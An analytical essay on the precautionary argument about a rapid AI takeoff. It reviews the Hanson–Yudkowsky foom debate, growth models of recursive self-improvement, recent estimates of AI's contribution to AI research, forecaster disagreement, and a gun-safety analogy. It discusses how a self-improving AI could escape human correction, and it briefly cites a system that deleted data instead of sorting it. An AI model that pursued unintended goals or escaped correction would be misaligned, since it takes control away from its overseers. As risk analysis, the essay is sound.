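# The precautionary argument about a rapid AI takeoff

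## The argument and the terms it uses

The precautionary argument about a rapid AI takeoff is that people should treat advanced artificial intelligence as dangerous before anyone has shown that it is. It concerns the possibility that an AI system could improve its own design, with each improvement making the next one easier, until within days or months its builders could no longer control it. Mathematicians, computer scientists and economists have disputed for decades whether this could happen, and nobody has found a way to calculate the odds. Defenders of the argument think people should take precautions anyway. They borrow the idea from the precautionary principle, a family of rules in environmental law that call for protective action before anyone has proved a serious harm likely.

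The argument runs as follows:

1. A very fast takeoff driven by an AI improving itself (a "foom") is possible.
2. Nobody can calculate its probability.
3. If it happens with a badly aimed AI, one whose goals differ from what people want, the loss is immense and permanent.
4. Caution costs far less than that loss.
5. So people should act as if the danger were real.

Premises 1 and 2 depend on the evidence about how fast AI could improve, which is covered next. Premises 3 and 4 compare a catastrophe with a delay, and they require a reason for weighing the two losses differently. An objection to premise 4 is that caution may also have large and unknown harms. The step from the premises to the conclusion requires a rule for acting without probabilities. The comparison with a gun that might be loaded provides an everyday rule, and decision theory provides stricter ones, such as maximin (choose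 the option whose worst outcome is least bad). Later questions are how much of the conclusion survives if takeoff is slow, and what "acting as if" would require of a laboratory or a government.

### Takeoff, foom and self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, adds the condition that the system ends up capable enough to control the fate of civilization. Premise 3 relies on that condition, because a brilliant system with no means of acting on the world could do only limited harm.

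"Foom" is the informal name for the extreme case, a local takeoff too fast for people to correct. "Local" means that it happens inside one project while everyone else, including other AI developers, stays roughly where they were. The exact duration matters less than the labels suggest. In a December 2008 post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated that processors running at two billion cycles a second perform about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week and about 10¹⁷ in two years. He expected a foom to be quick by human standards, but he thought that one lasting two years would support his argument just as well. The economist Robin Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of. At this point they disagreed about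 whether outsiders would notice in time, and the precautionary argument depends on the same question.

A foom is driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Plenty of software improves itself without this feedback loop. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, can process its own source code and run faster as a result. A second pass achieves little, because the first made the compiler faster but no better at finding improvements. The compiler is one of Yudkowsky's examples in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their 2008 blog exchange.

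An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an AI's first round of redesigning itself takes twelve months. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, ten rounds take just under two years, and the total never exceeds two years however many rounds follow. If each round instead uses up the easy improvements, so that the next takes a tenth longer, ten rounds take about sixteen years. The two cases differ only in the ratio of each round's length to the previous one's, and nobody knows what that ratio would be for an AI that could do all of its own research. Yudkowsky himself treated the returns on this kind of reinvestment as an open problem in his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

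### From Good to the foom debate

The idea is much older than the term. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

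*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the classic statement of the intelligence explosion, argues for hurrying. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Anyone who accepts premise 1 still needs premises 3 and 4 to conclude that people should go slowly. Good would presumably have disputed premise 4, since he thought the danger to human survival lay in not having the machine.

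Yudkowsky based a warning on the same mechanism. By about 2006 he was writing that an AI might grow in intelligence extremely fast, and he gave recursive self-improvement as the obvious reason. In June 2008 he argued that past growth is a poor guide because every process that has produced complicated things on Earth has left its own machinery almost unchanged, with rare exceptions such as the arrival of sex in evolution. Natural selection produced cats, but cats do not redesign natural selection. Scientists build on earlier science with brains that science has not rebuilt. On this view, an AI that could rewrite itself completely would have no such fixed part.

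Hanson disagreed, and he and Yudkowsky debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. The exchange established "foom" as a term. In November, Hanson published a summary of Yudkowsky's case titled "AI Go Foom", and Yudkowsky replied that an AI feeding its ideas back into its own design would follow a flat curve below some threshold and a "FOOM" curve above it.

Yudkowsky held that an AI that becomes good enough at designing itself will improve in a cascade until it nears the limits of its hardware, probably within one project. By default, he thought, the researchers who built such an AI would understand it only shallowly. Its values might drift as it changed itself, and would then freeze for good once it had learned to guarantee that later changes would preserve them. After that, nobody could correct the mistake, which makes the loss in premise 3 permanent.

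Hanson accepted that the design of a mind can affect how fast it grows. He also accepted that if such a takeover were coming and nobody could stop every other project, the only reasonable course would be to try to be first with an AI whose goals people really knew. But he could not believe that an AI would grow so fast. He estimated that this would require growth of over twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, in roughly a week (Hanson and Yudkowsky). He added that most useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he doubted that one team could do without them. Yudkowsky rejected the growth figure. He expected some years of work to reach the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before the AI had nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), and more improvement after that.

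Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about what to compare AI with. Hanson compared it with economic growth and earlier inventions. Yudkowsky thought the proper comparisons were the origins of life and of human minds, and Hanson asked why anyone should accept those. Neither had a test that would have obliged the other to switch, and a live rematch in June 2011 did not provide one. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson reported that the audience vote went from 45–40 for Yudkowsky before the debate to 33–32 for Hanson afterwards. He added that this probably meant little, since contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. He still considered it "quite unlikely" that one team would find a design powerful enough to go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

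Others have since argued for gradual growth, chiefly the AI researcher Paul Christiano in a 2018 essay. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a later round of the dispute, reports that Christiano himself puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. That is high for the leading gradualist, and it gives premise 1 some support, as far as expert opinion can, though a fast takeoff could still be slower or less local than the one Hanson disputed.

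### Risk and uncertainty

Christiano's estimate of one in three is a different kind of probability from the one-in-three chance of rolling a one or a two with a fair die. The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction in 1921, using "risk" for cases in which people know the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not. The odds for a die are known because its six faces are alike in every respect that affects the roll, and anyone who doubts the odds can throw it a thousand times and count. An insurer who sells fire cover also deals in risk, because the odds of a fire can be estimated from how often houses have burned in the past. A foom is a case of uncertainty, because it has never happened, so there are no past trials to count, and there is no set of equally likely outcomes from which to calculate the odds.

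Premise 2 therefore treats a foom as a case of uncertainty. This does not imply that a foom is likely, or that its probability is one half. Researchers can still give numerical estimates. If one estimates one in a hundred and another one in three, both may have reasoned carefully, but they have no record of similar events that would help them decide which estimate to revise. Some decision theorists reject Knight's distinction because a rational person can always name the odds at which she would bet. She can, but her odds express her own degree of belief, and two people with the same evidence may name very different odds.

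Premise 2 is also too weak. If someone proved that the chance of a foom is below one in a billion, the premise would remain true, because nobody would know the exact probability, but hardly anyone would think the matter urgent. The argument needs the stronger claim that nobody can show the chance to be negligible.

### Three strengths of precaution

Lawmakers faced a similar difficulty with pollution. In the 1970s, as forests and seas deteriorated, German legislators restricted substances they suspected of causing the damage, although the evidence was inconclusive. "Precautionary principle" translates the German name for this approach, *Vorsorgeprinzip*. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.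 Many later treaties and laws have followed this wording. In January 1998, a group of 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists went further at a meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. They called for precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and they placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

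These wordings contain three different rules. The weakest, Rio's, is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Under this rule, a government could still decline to regulate AI because of the expense, but not merely because nobody has proved a foom likely. A stronger rule, found in the first half of the Wingspread statement, is that uncertainty justifies action, so a credible threat of grave harm is already a reason to act. The strongest rule is that the proposer must prove safety. Applied strictly, it would bar a company from building a self-improving system until the company had shown that people would stay in control of it.

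Writers on AI have mostly used stricter versions of the precautionary principle. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, argued that companies should have to show that their AI products are safe, and they considered recursively self-improving AI the most dangerous kind. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), wrote that if countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, they could simply apply the precautionary principle and avoid every experiment with a "non-trivial risk" of producing an uncontrolled AGI. Someone would still have to judge which risks are trivial, and premise 2 makes that judgement hard. *AI Ethics*, a teaching page from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, raises a more basic doubt about whether the principle helps at all when the benefits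 of AI are as uncertain as its harms.

The conclusion of the five-step argument matches the middle rule, that uncertainty justifies action. Rio's rule is too weak to support that conclusion, since a government can reject uncertainty as an excuse for inaction and still find good reasons to do nothing. The demand for proof of safety goes beyond what the premises support. Premise 4 compares the downsides of caution with the loss it might prevent, but a strict demand for proof would apply however large those downsides were. A person can therefore consistently accept the conclusion and think that Hunt and Yampolskiy ask for too much.

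### A policy and a forecast

The conclusion of the precautionary argument is a policy, "treat it as dangerous," rather than a forecast, "it is dangerous." Similarly, a driver fastens her seat belt without expecting to crash, and an instructor teaches students to handle every gun as loaded while knowing that many are empty. Evidence that a foom is unlikely counts directly against the forecast, but it defeats the policy only if the chance becomes so small, or the precautions so burdensome, that the precautions are no longer worth taking. Likewise, defenders who establish the policy cannot then speak as though they had shown that a foom is coming.

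Hanson's view at the end of the 2008 debate shows that someone can reject the forecast of a rapid takeoff and still accept a modest version of the precautionary policy. He thought Yudkowsky's scenario improbable, but he approved of Yudkowsky's work on what a superintelligent AI should aim at, and told him that someone should be doing it "even if the chances of it happening are rather small". He objected that people who overestimated the chance would give the scenario too much attention and neglect other important ones.

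## What is known about whether AI would take off fast

An equation with two constants is enough to show why nobody can calculate the probability of a foom. Let I stand for the capability of an AI that does its own research, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dI/dt = c · I^k

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant c sets the pace at the start, and the exponent k measures how strongly capability speeds up further progress. If k = 1, an AI that becomes twice as capable also improves twice as fast. If k is lower, doubling its capability less than doubles its speed of improvement, as happens when the easy improvements run out. If k is higher, doubling its capability more than doubles that speed.

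If capability I starts at 1 and c = 1 per year, then with k = 0.5, capability after t years is (1 + t/2)², which is 4 after two years. With k = 1, growth is exponential, and capability after two years is e², or about 7.4. With k = 1.5, capability is 1/(1 − t/2)², which diverges to infinity at two years. No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so the divergence means that growth keeps speeding up until it meets some limit that the equation omits, such as the supply of chips.

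The long-run outcome is very sensitive to k near 1, as these values of I show:

| k | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 613 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 8,103 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 10 billion |
| 1.5 | 4 | diverges | – |

After one year, an AI with k = 0.9 and one with k = 1.1 differ in capability by only about 10%, so someone whose measurements could be off by that much would struggle to tell them apart. After nine years, the first has improved about 600-fold and the second ten-billion-fold, and a year later the second's capability goes to infinity in the equation. The same equation fits the earlier example of an AI that redesigns itself in rounds. If each round doubles capability, k is 2 when each round takes half as long as the one before, and about 0.86 when each takes 10% longer.

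Researchers have little evidence for estimating k so precisely. The equation describes an AI that does all of its own research, and no such AI has a track record. Present progress also depends on human researchers and fast-growing purchases of chips, so researchers can't infer from its pace what AI would achieve alone. k might also change over time, since an AI could exhaust one kind of improvement and get stuck on another. Capability has no natural unit either, so k depends on the scale chosen. Squaring the scale changes a k of 0.5 to 0.75 and a k of 1.5 to 1.25. That leaves the threshold at 1, but a logarithmic scale turns exponential growth, where k is 1, into linear growth, where k is 0.

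### Attempts to measure the feedback

A group made up mostly of economists has made the most direct attempt to quantify the feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to fully autonomous growth. Two of the group explained this in a July research note from METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The group instead looks for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

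They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of capability. They ask how much the flow of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If the flow rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself, and if it rises by less, progress fizzles out. The percentage by which the flow rises is the k in the growth equation, with efficiency in place of I.

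Two feedback loops affect whether AI progress would keep accelerating. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the strength of the first loop has been well below 1, the level at which a constant number of researchers could sustain steady progress, so these industries have needed ever more researchers. AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the second loop makes up the shortfall. Cunningham and colleagues show that even fully automating AI research would not guarantee Good's intelligence explosion, because progress could still slow as ideas became harder to find.

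To estimate whether the second loop is strong enough, they multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, or how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort. They put this at 1, because both seem to have roughly tripled each year.
2. The rise in research effort when AI becomes more capable. Hardly any direct evidence exists for this one.
3. The rise in capability when algorithms improve. They estimate about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmark results, for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

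The product exceeds 1 if one more point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. The group compared this threshold with productivity gains at the AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

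This result depends on a calibration that uses a disputed estimate, that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The same paper lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year across all of AI development. Using tenfold and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Using 2.5-fold, which is also on the list, raises the threshold to about 18%. It would rise further if research effort has lately grown much faster than threefold a year, which is possible because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and does not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. That conclusion seems right, given how easily the answer changes.

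Acceleration might also be hard to notice when it begins. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number measures how strong the feedback from self-improvement is relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one generation of AI to the next. The number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1. The first-year column of the table above shows this. A government that waited for visible acceleration might therefore act too late, but treating every fast year as the start of a rapid takeoff would raise many false alarms.

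### Forethought's estimate of a software explosion

While Cunningham and colleagues ask whether acceleration has begun, Davidson and Houlden (2025) study what would follow if AI could already do all of the research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, they imagine a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company has a fixed stock of chips, so any further progress has to come from better software.

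Their central parameter is r, the return to software research. Like k, it has a threshold at 1, above which progress accelerates, but it is a different quantity. In their model, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p reflects how much is gained by adding more research labour in parallel. In the growth equation the corresponding factor is 2^(1 − k). Setting the two equal gives

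k = 1 + p(1 − 1/r)

If p is one half, a value chosen here for illustration, an r of 3.6 corresponds to a k of about 1.36. Anyone who mistook r for k would expect a much faster takeoff than the model implies.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Under the same illustrative p, k would range from 0.25 to 1.36, with a middle value of about 1.08. At the middle value, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last. At the low end, each takes about 68% more time, and progress soon fades. Their best guess is therefore just above the threshold, but their range includes both progress speeding up and progress slowing down.

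They then simulated many possible futures, varying r, the initial speed-up from automating research (between 2-fold and 32-fold), and the total improvement available before software reaches its limits (between 6 and 16 factors of ten). As software approaches those limits, r falls, so even an explosive start eventually slows. They found about a 60% chance that AI would make at least three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within one year. The chance of ten years' progress was about 20% within one year and about 10% within four months. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT.

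These percentages apply only if AI research is fully automated and nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. They also depend on guesses about the inputs, especially about how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not trust its specific numbers, but they defend an intermediate view, in which progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today's but would not be thirty times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI. That would count as a fast takeoff for many purposes. A model of software progress cannot show whether it would be too fast for people to correct.

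### What AI contributes to AI research now

Both models depend on how much AI adds to research, and AI companies have begun to publish figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a change from chatbots whose short pieces of code people copied into their own files to agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of its findings. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, the company's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's spending on coding agents there, which he describes as rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day by late August.

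These figures are evidence of heavy use and make it hard to argue that AI is irrelevant to AI research, but they do not give a value for k. An engineer who merges eight times as much code has not necessarily made eight times as many discoveries, and a company may spend more on agents because it expects a benefit it has not yet measured. Self-reports are also unreliable. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey credited AI with a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold figure at Anthropic. A 2025 METR experiment found that AI had reduced the productivity of experienced software developers.

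Researchers who have looked at discoveries themselves have found that AI agents contributed less. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from an observation by several prominent commentators that agents can advance frontier research on their own but pick only the low-hanging fruit. It compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. This matters for forecasting because easy gains can look like the start of a rapid takeoff and then run out.

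METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed took people about 16 hours of work and cost about $2,500, though it stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each in computing and had them work independently from record 78, which people had already optimised heavily. The agents made only small contributions.

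Starting so late in the contest made the task hard for the agents, but it fairly tested whether they could keep making progress after the easy gains were gone. The result, which METR published in July 2026, may not hold for newer models. Willison guesses that OpenAI's spending on agents rose fastest when its researchers gained access to one that was later released as GPT-6 Astra.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

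The philosopher David Thorstad makes a systematic case against a rapid takeoff in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion assume a rate of growth that they have not justified. He cites the economic finding that good ideas become harder to find. Chip makers, for example, kept improving their products at a steady rate only by employing many times more researchers than they had in the 1970s. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess.

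The evidence from chip making is strong for research by people, and it should lower confidence that k exceeds 1. It is weaker for research by AI, because the output of chip research did not turn into more chip researchers, whereas better algorithms may increase the supply of capable AI researchers. This is the second loop in the model by Cunningham and colleagues. The evidence from chess is hard to interpret because players measure strength on the Elo scale, where equal steps multiply the odds of winning by equal factors. Linear growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad shows that his opponents have not established a rapid takeoff, but he does not establish that the returns on automated research would be too low for one.

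Bottlenecks are a more specific reason to doubt a fast takeoff. Suppose that training a model consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI learns to run the second with a hundredth of the computing power but cannot improve the first. Total computing falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency does not quite double. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". During the spurt, the feedback could exceed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, then fall below it as the first process came to account for most of the computing power used.

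Chips could be a bottleneck in two ways. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so ten thousand brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Some improved algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so they would achieve little until the company bought more chips. Politics may further limit the supply of computing power. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Nobody knows how much these constraints would slow progress. An attempt to measure how well research labour can substitute for experimental computing was inconclusive, and according to the METR note, the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming.

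### How far forecasters disagree

The theory is unsettled, so many people have asked forecasters, but the answers are hard to compare because the questions differ. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.) The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously.

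Clark's forecast and the superforecasters' are compatible because they concern different events. Clark predicted that AI would be able to do the work. The METR forecasters were predicting whether progress would become much faster, and bottlenecks could prevent that even if Clark is right. Neither forecast gives the chance that people would lose control.

Other forecasts concern how long a takeoff would last once it had begun. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made one for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. As Davidson and Houlden summarise it, their median was eight months from an AI that codes better than any person to one that is superintelligent at AI research, and about five more months to superintelligence in every intellectual field. Davidson and Houlden's own model gives roughly a 20% chance of something faster than that. In 2014, the philosopher Nick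 Bostrom thought a transition could plausibly take days or weeks, and Yudkowsky, in a 2013 report, allowed for anything from years down to seconds. By contrast, the economic modellers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that an explosion driven by software would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

Forecasts of this kind can also change quickly. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, Mandel (2023) tracked a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the time between a weak form of AGI and superintelligence. The median answer fell from about 14 months at the start of November 2022 to about 8 months by 20 July 2023. It may have been reasonable to revise the forecast after ChatGPT appeared during that period, but ChatGPT was evidence mainly about how soon AGI might arrive. Nobody had observed a takeoff and seen how long it lasted.

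### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Some critics conclude that such numbers should have no role in policy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue this about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They accept in principle that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that nobody can justify these particular estimates. They say a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail.

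One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events in the past, as insurers do. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable group of past cases, or "reference class". Proposed substitutes include the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither provides much evidence about whether people could build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Mandel similarly calls the risk from AGI an extreme version of the reference class problem.

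The second way is to calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones and can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. No tested theory allows this for AI. The growth equation, for example, gives a precise answer for any k but no way to find k.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert then put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record would not show whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of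 every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better.

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson replied a few weeks later in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), arguing that extinction by AI has components and that each has precedents. AI already outperforms people at chess and Go, which bears on whether it could do so generally. Existing systems have pursued goals that their designers did not intend, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly and instead deleted it. Invasive species have wiped out native ones, and people have driven many less capable species to extinction. A forecaster can use such cases to estimate the probability of each component, then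 multiply the probabilities. Tokson would favour regulation even without this estimate, since he also recommends maximin, which requires no probabilities.

Tokson is right that the estimates have some basis in evidence. The danger would deserve less attention if AI had never exceeded people at anything and had never misinterpreted an instruction. But multiplying the components can compound their uncertainty. Suppose an optimist gives the three components probabilities of 20%, 5% and 1%, and a pessimist gives 90%, 50% and 50%. The optimist's product is one in ten thousand and the pessimist's is more than one in five, a larger ratio than for any single component.

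The choice of precedents is also open to dispute. Tokson cites invasive species that caused extinctions, but many species that people carry to new places cause none, and counting those too would give a much lower figure. The second component is the chance that a superintelligent AI would have harmful goals after its developers had tried to prevent it. A forecaster can't simply use the rate of unintended behaviour in today's systems for this, because those systems provide only indirect evidence about it.

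Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, warns that "means are misleading" when someone multiplies probabilities that are uncertain over several orders of magnitude. Suppose, as an extreme example, that each of three components is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 100%. The average for each is 50.5%, and the product of the averages is about 13%. Yet the true product is 1% or less in seven of the eight possible combinations, and the average is high only because catastrophe is certain in the eighth. Someone who hears "13%" may picture a moderate danger, when the evidence points to either a small danger or an overwhelming one. The average is still the right figure for calculating an expected loss, so a large mean can justify precautions even if the danger is probably small.

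Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about extinction figures. They complained about estimates that differ a hundredfold, so Tokson does not answer them by objecting that regulators need not wait for a risk to be exact "to the last decimal place". He also relies on a survey in which, he reports, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10% or more, but the tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100. Differences in the question and in who answered could explain the gap, but a government would still need a reason to use one figure and ignore the other.

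Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less damaging to estimates of takeoff speed. They approve of forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, because forecasters can test themselves on such questions repeatedly. The gain in research productivity from each new model can also be tested repeatedly, and AI companies could measure it with controlled trials. Better measurements could show whether the feedback is approaching the threshold, even if nobody can say what a superintelligent AI would then do.

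Their policy advice, however, goes further than their argument supports. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that estimate also lacks a reference class or a tested theory. The same standard applies to anyone who dismisses a rapid takeoff as a one-in-a-million event, because a good record of forecasting elections is not enough to validate either that figure or one in ten.

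## The rule that every gun is loaded

If nobody can defend a probability for a rapid takeoff, the precautionary argument needs a rule that people can follow without one. Firearms training provides the everyday model. The small-arms expert Jeff Cooper taught four rules of gun safety, which The Firing Line's *Jeff Cooper's Rules of Gun Safety* reproduces with explanations from a pistol manual by Greg Morrison. In substance they are:

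1. All guns are always loaded.
2. Never point a gun at anything you are unwilling to destroy.
3. Keep your finger off the trigger until you have the sights on the target.
4. Be sure of your target and of what lies behind it.

The list took some time to settle. KR Training's *Jeff Cooper's Three?* describes a document from Cooper's training school, Gunsite, that has only three rules and dates from about 1978.

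The rule that every gun is loaded is literally false, and shooters know it. Shooting Illustrated's *Understanding Gun Safety Rule No. 1* (2018) calls it probably the least understood of the four rules, because people who have just unloaded a gun, or have its parts lying on a bench, object that it can't be true. A reader commenting on Soldier Systems' *The Rules from The Man Himself* (2014) asked how gunsmiths could work, or anyone could inspect a barrel, if all guns were always loaded. Gun Talk's *The 4 Rules of Firearms Safety* says the rule is "not a statement of physical fact". It means that people should not base how they handle a gun on whether it is loaded.

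Instructors disagree about how strictly to word the rule. Morrison rejects "as if they were loaded" because it implies that the guns are really unloaded, and so invites people to obey the rule only partly. American Rifleman's *Always Loaded* objects to "until verified otherwise" because the phrase suggests that loaded and unloaded guns have different rules, and that someone who has checked a gun may then point it at people. But Grammel uses the "as if" wording in *Gun safety is a must*, a US Air Force page, and The Truth About Guns' *The Four Rules of Gun Safety* asks people to treat a gun as loaded "at least until" they have verified for themselves that it is not.

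Morrison's wording is an overstatement, chosen because people obey it. That is reasonable on a shooting range, where the instructor and students want the same thing and nobody is weighing evidence. It would be a poor model for arguing about AI in public, because it would present a precautionary policy as a forecast.

### Why the rule works for guns

The rule is sensible because checks sometimes fail, people handle guns often, a gunshot can do permanent harm, and following the rule is almost no trouble. A person checking a gun can, for instance, remove the magazine but leave a round in the chamber. GUNSweek's *The 4 rules of gun safety* says that many fatal mistakes happen while people are checking a firearm's state, often because they do not understand how it works.

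Some invented figures show how these conditions combine. Suppose a person who judges a gun to be unloaded is wrong once in 10,000 times. If she makes this judgement 1,000 times a year, she has about a 10% chance of being wrong at least once in a year and about a 98% chance over forty years. A million people like her would make about 100,000 such mistakes a year. Yet each time she judges a gun to be unloaded, there is a 99.99% chance that she is right.

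Now suppose that people relax when they think a gun is empty, and that once in a hundred handlings they point it at somebody and pull the trigger. The 100,000 mistakes then cause 1,000 shootings a year. If people instead keep to the rules about the muzzle and the trigger, and accidentally break each rule once in a thousand handlings, a mistake leads to a shooting only when they break both at once. The expected number of shootings falls to one every ten years.

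That calculation treats the two lapses as independent. Gun Talk makes the same point without numbers. A finger on the trigger hurts nobody if the muzzle points somewhere safe, so no single lapse is catastrophic. But someone who believes a gun is empty has no reason to watch either the muzzle or the trigger, so that belief can remove both safeguards at once. The first rule keeps the belief from affecting how she handles the gun, though she may still believe, correctly, that it is almost certainly empty.

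The ease of following the rules matters as much as the error rate. If the rules added an hour each time someone handled a gun, a million people would spend a billion hours a year to prevent 1,000 shootings. At a million hours per shooting, which is longer than a human life, a sensible instructor would look for a different rule.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Checks on AI are at least as fallible as checks on guns. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate when Epic validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent skill came from doctors who already suspected an infection.

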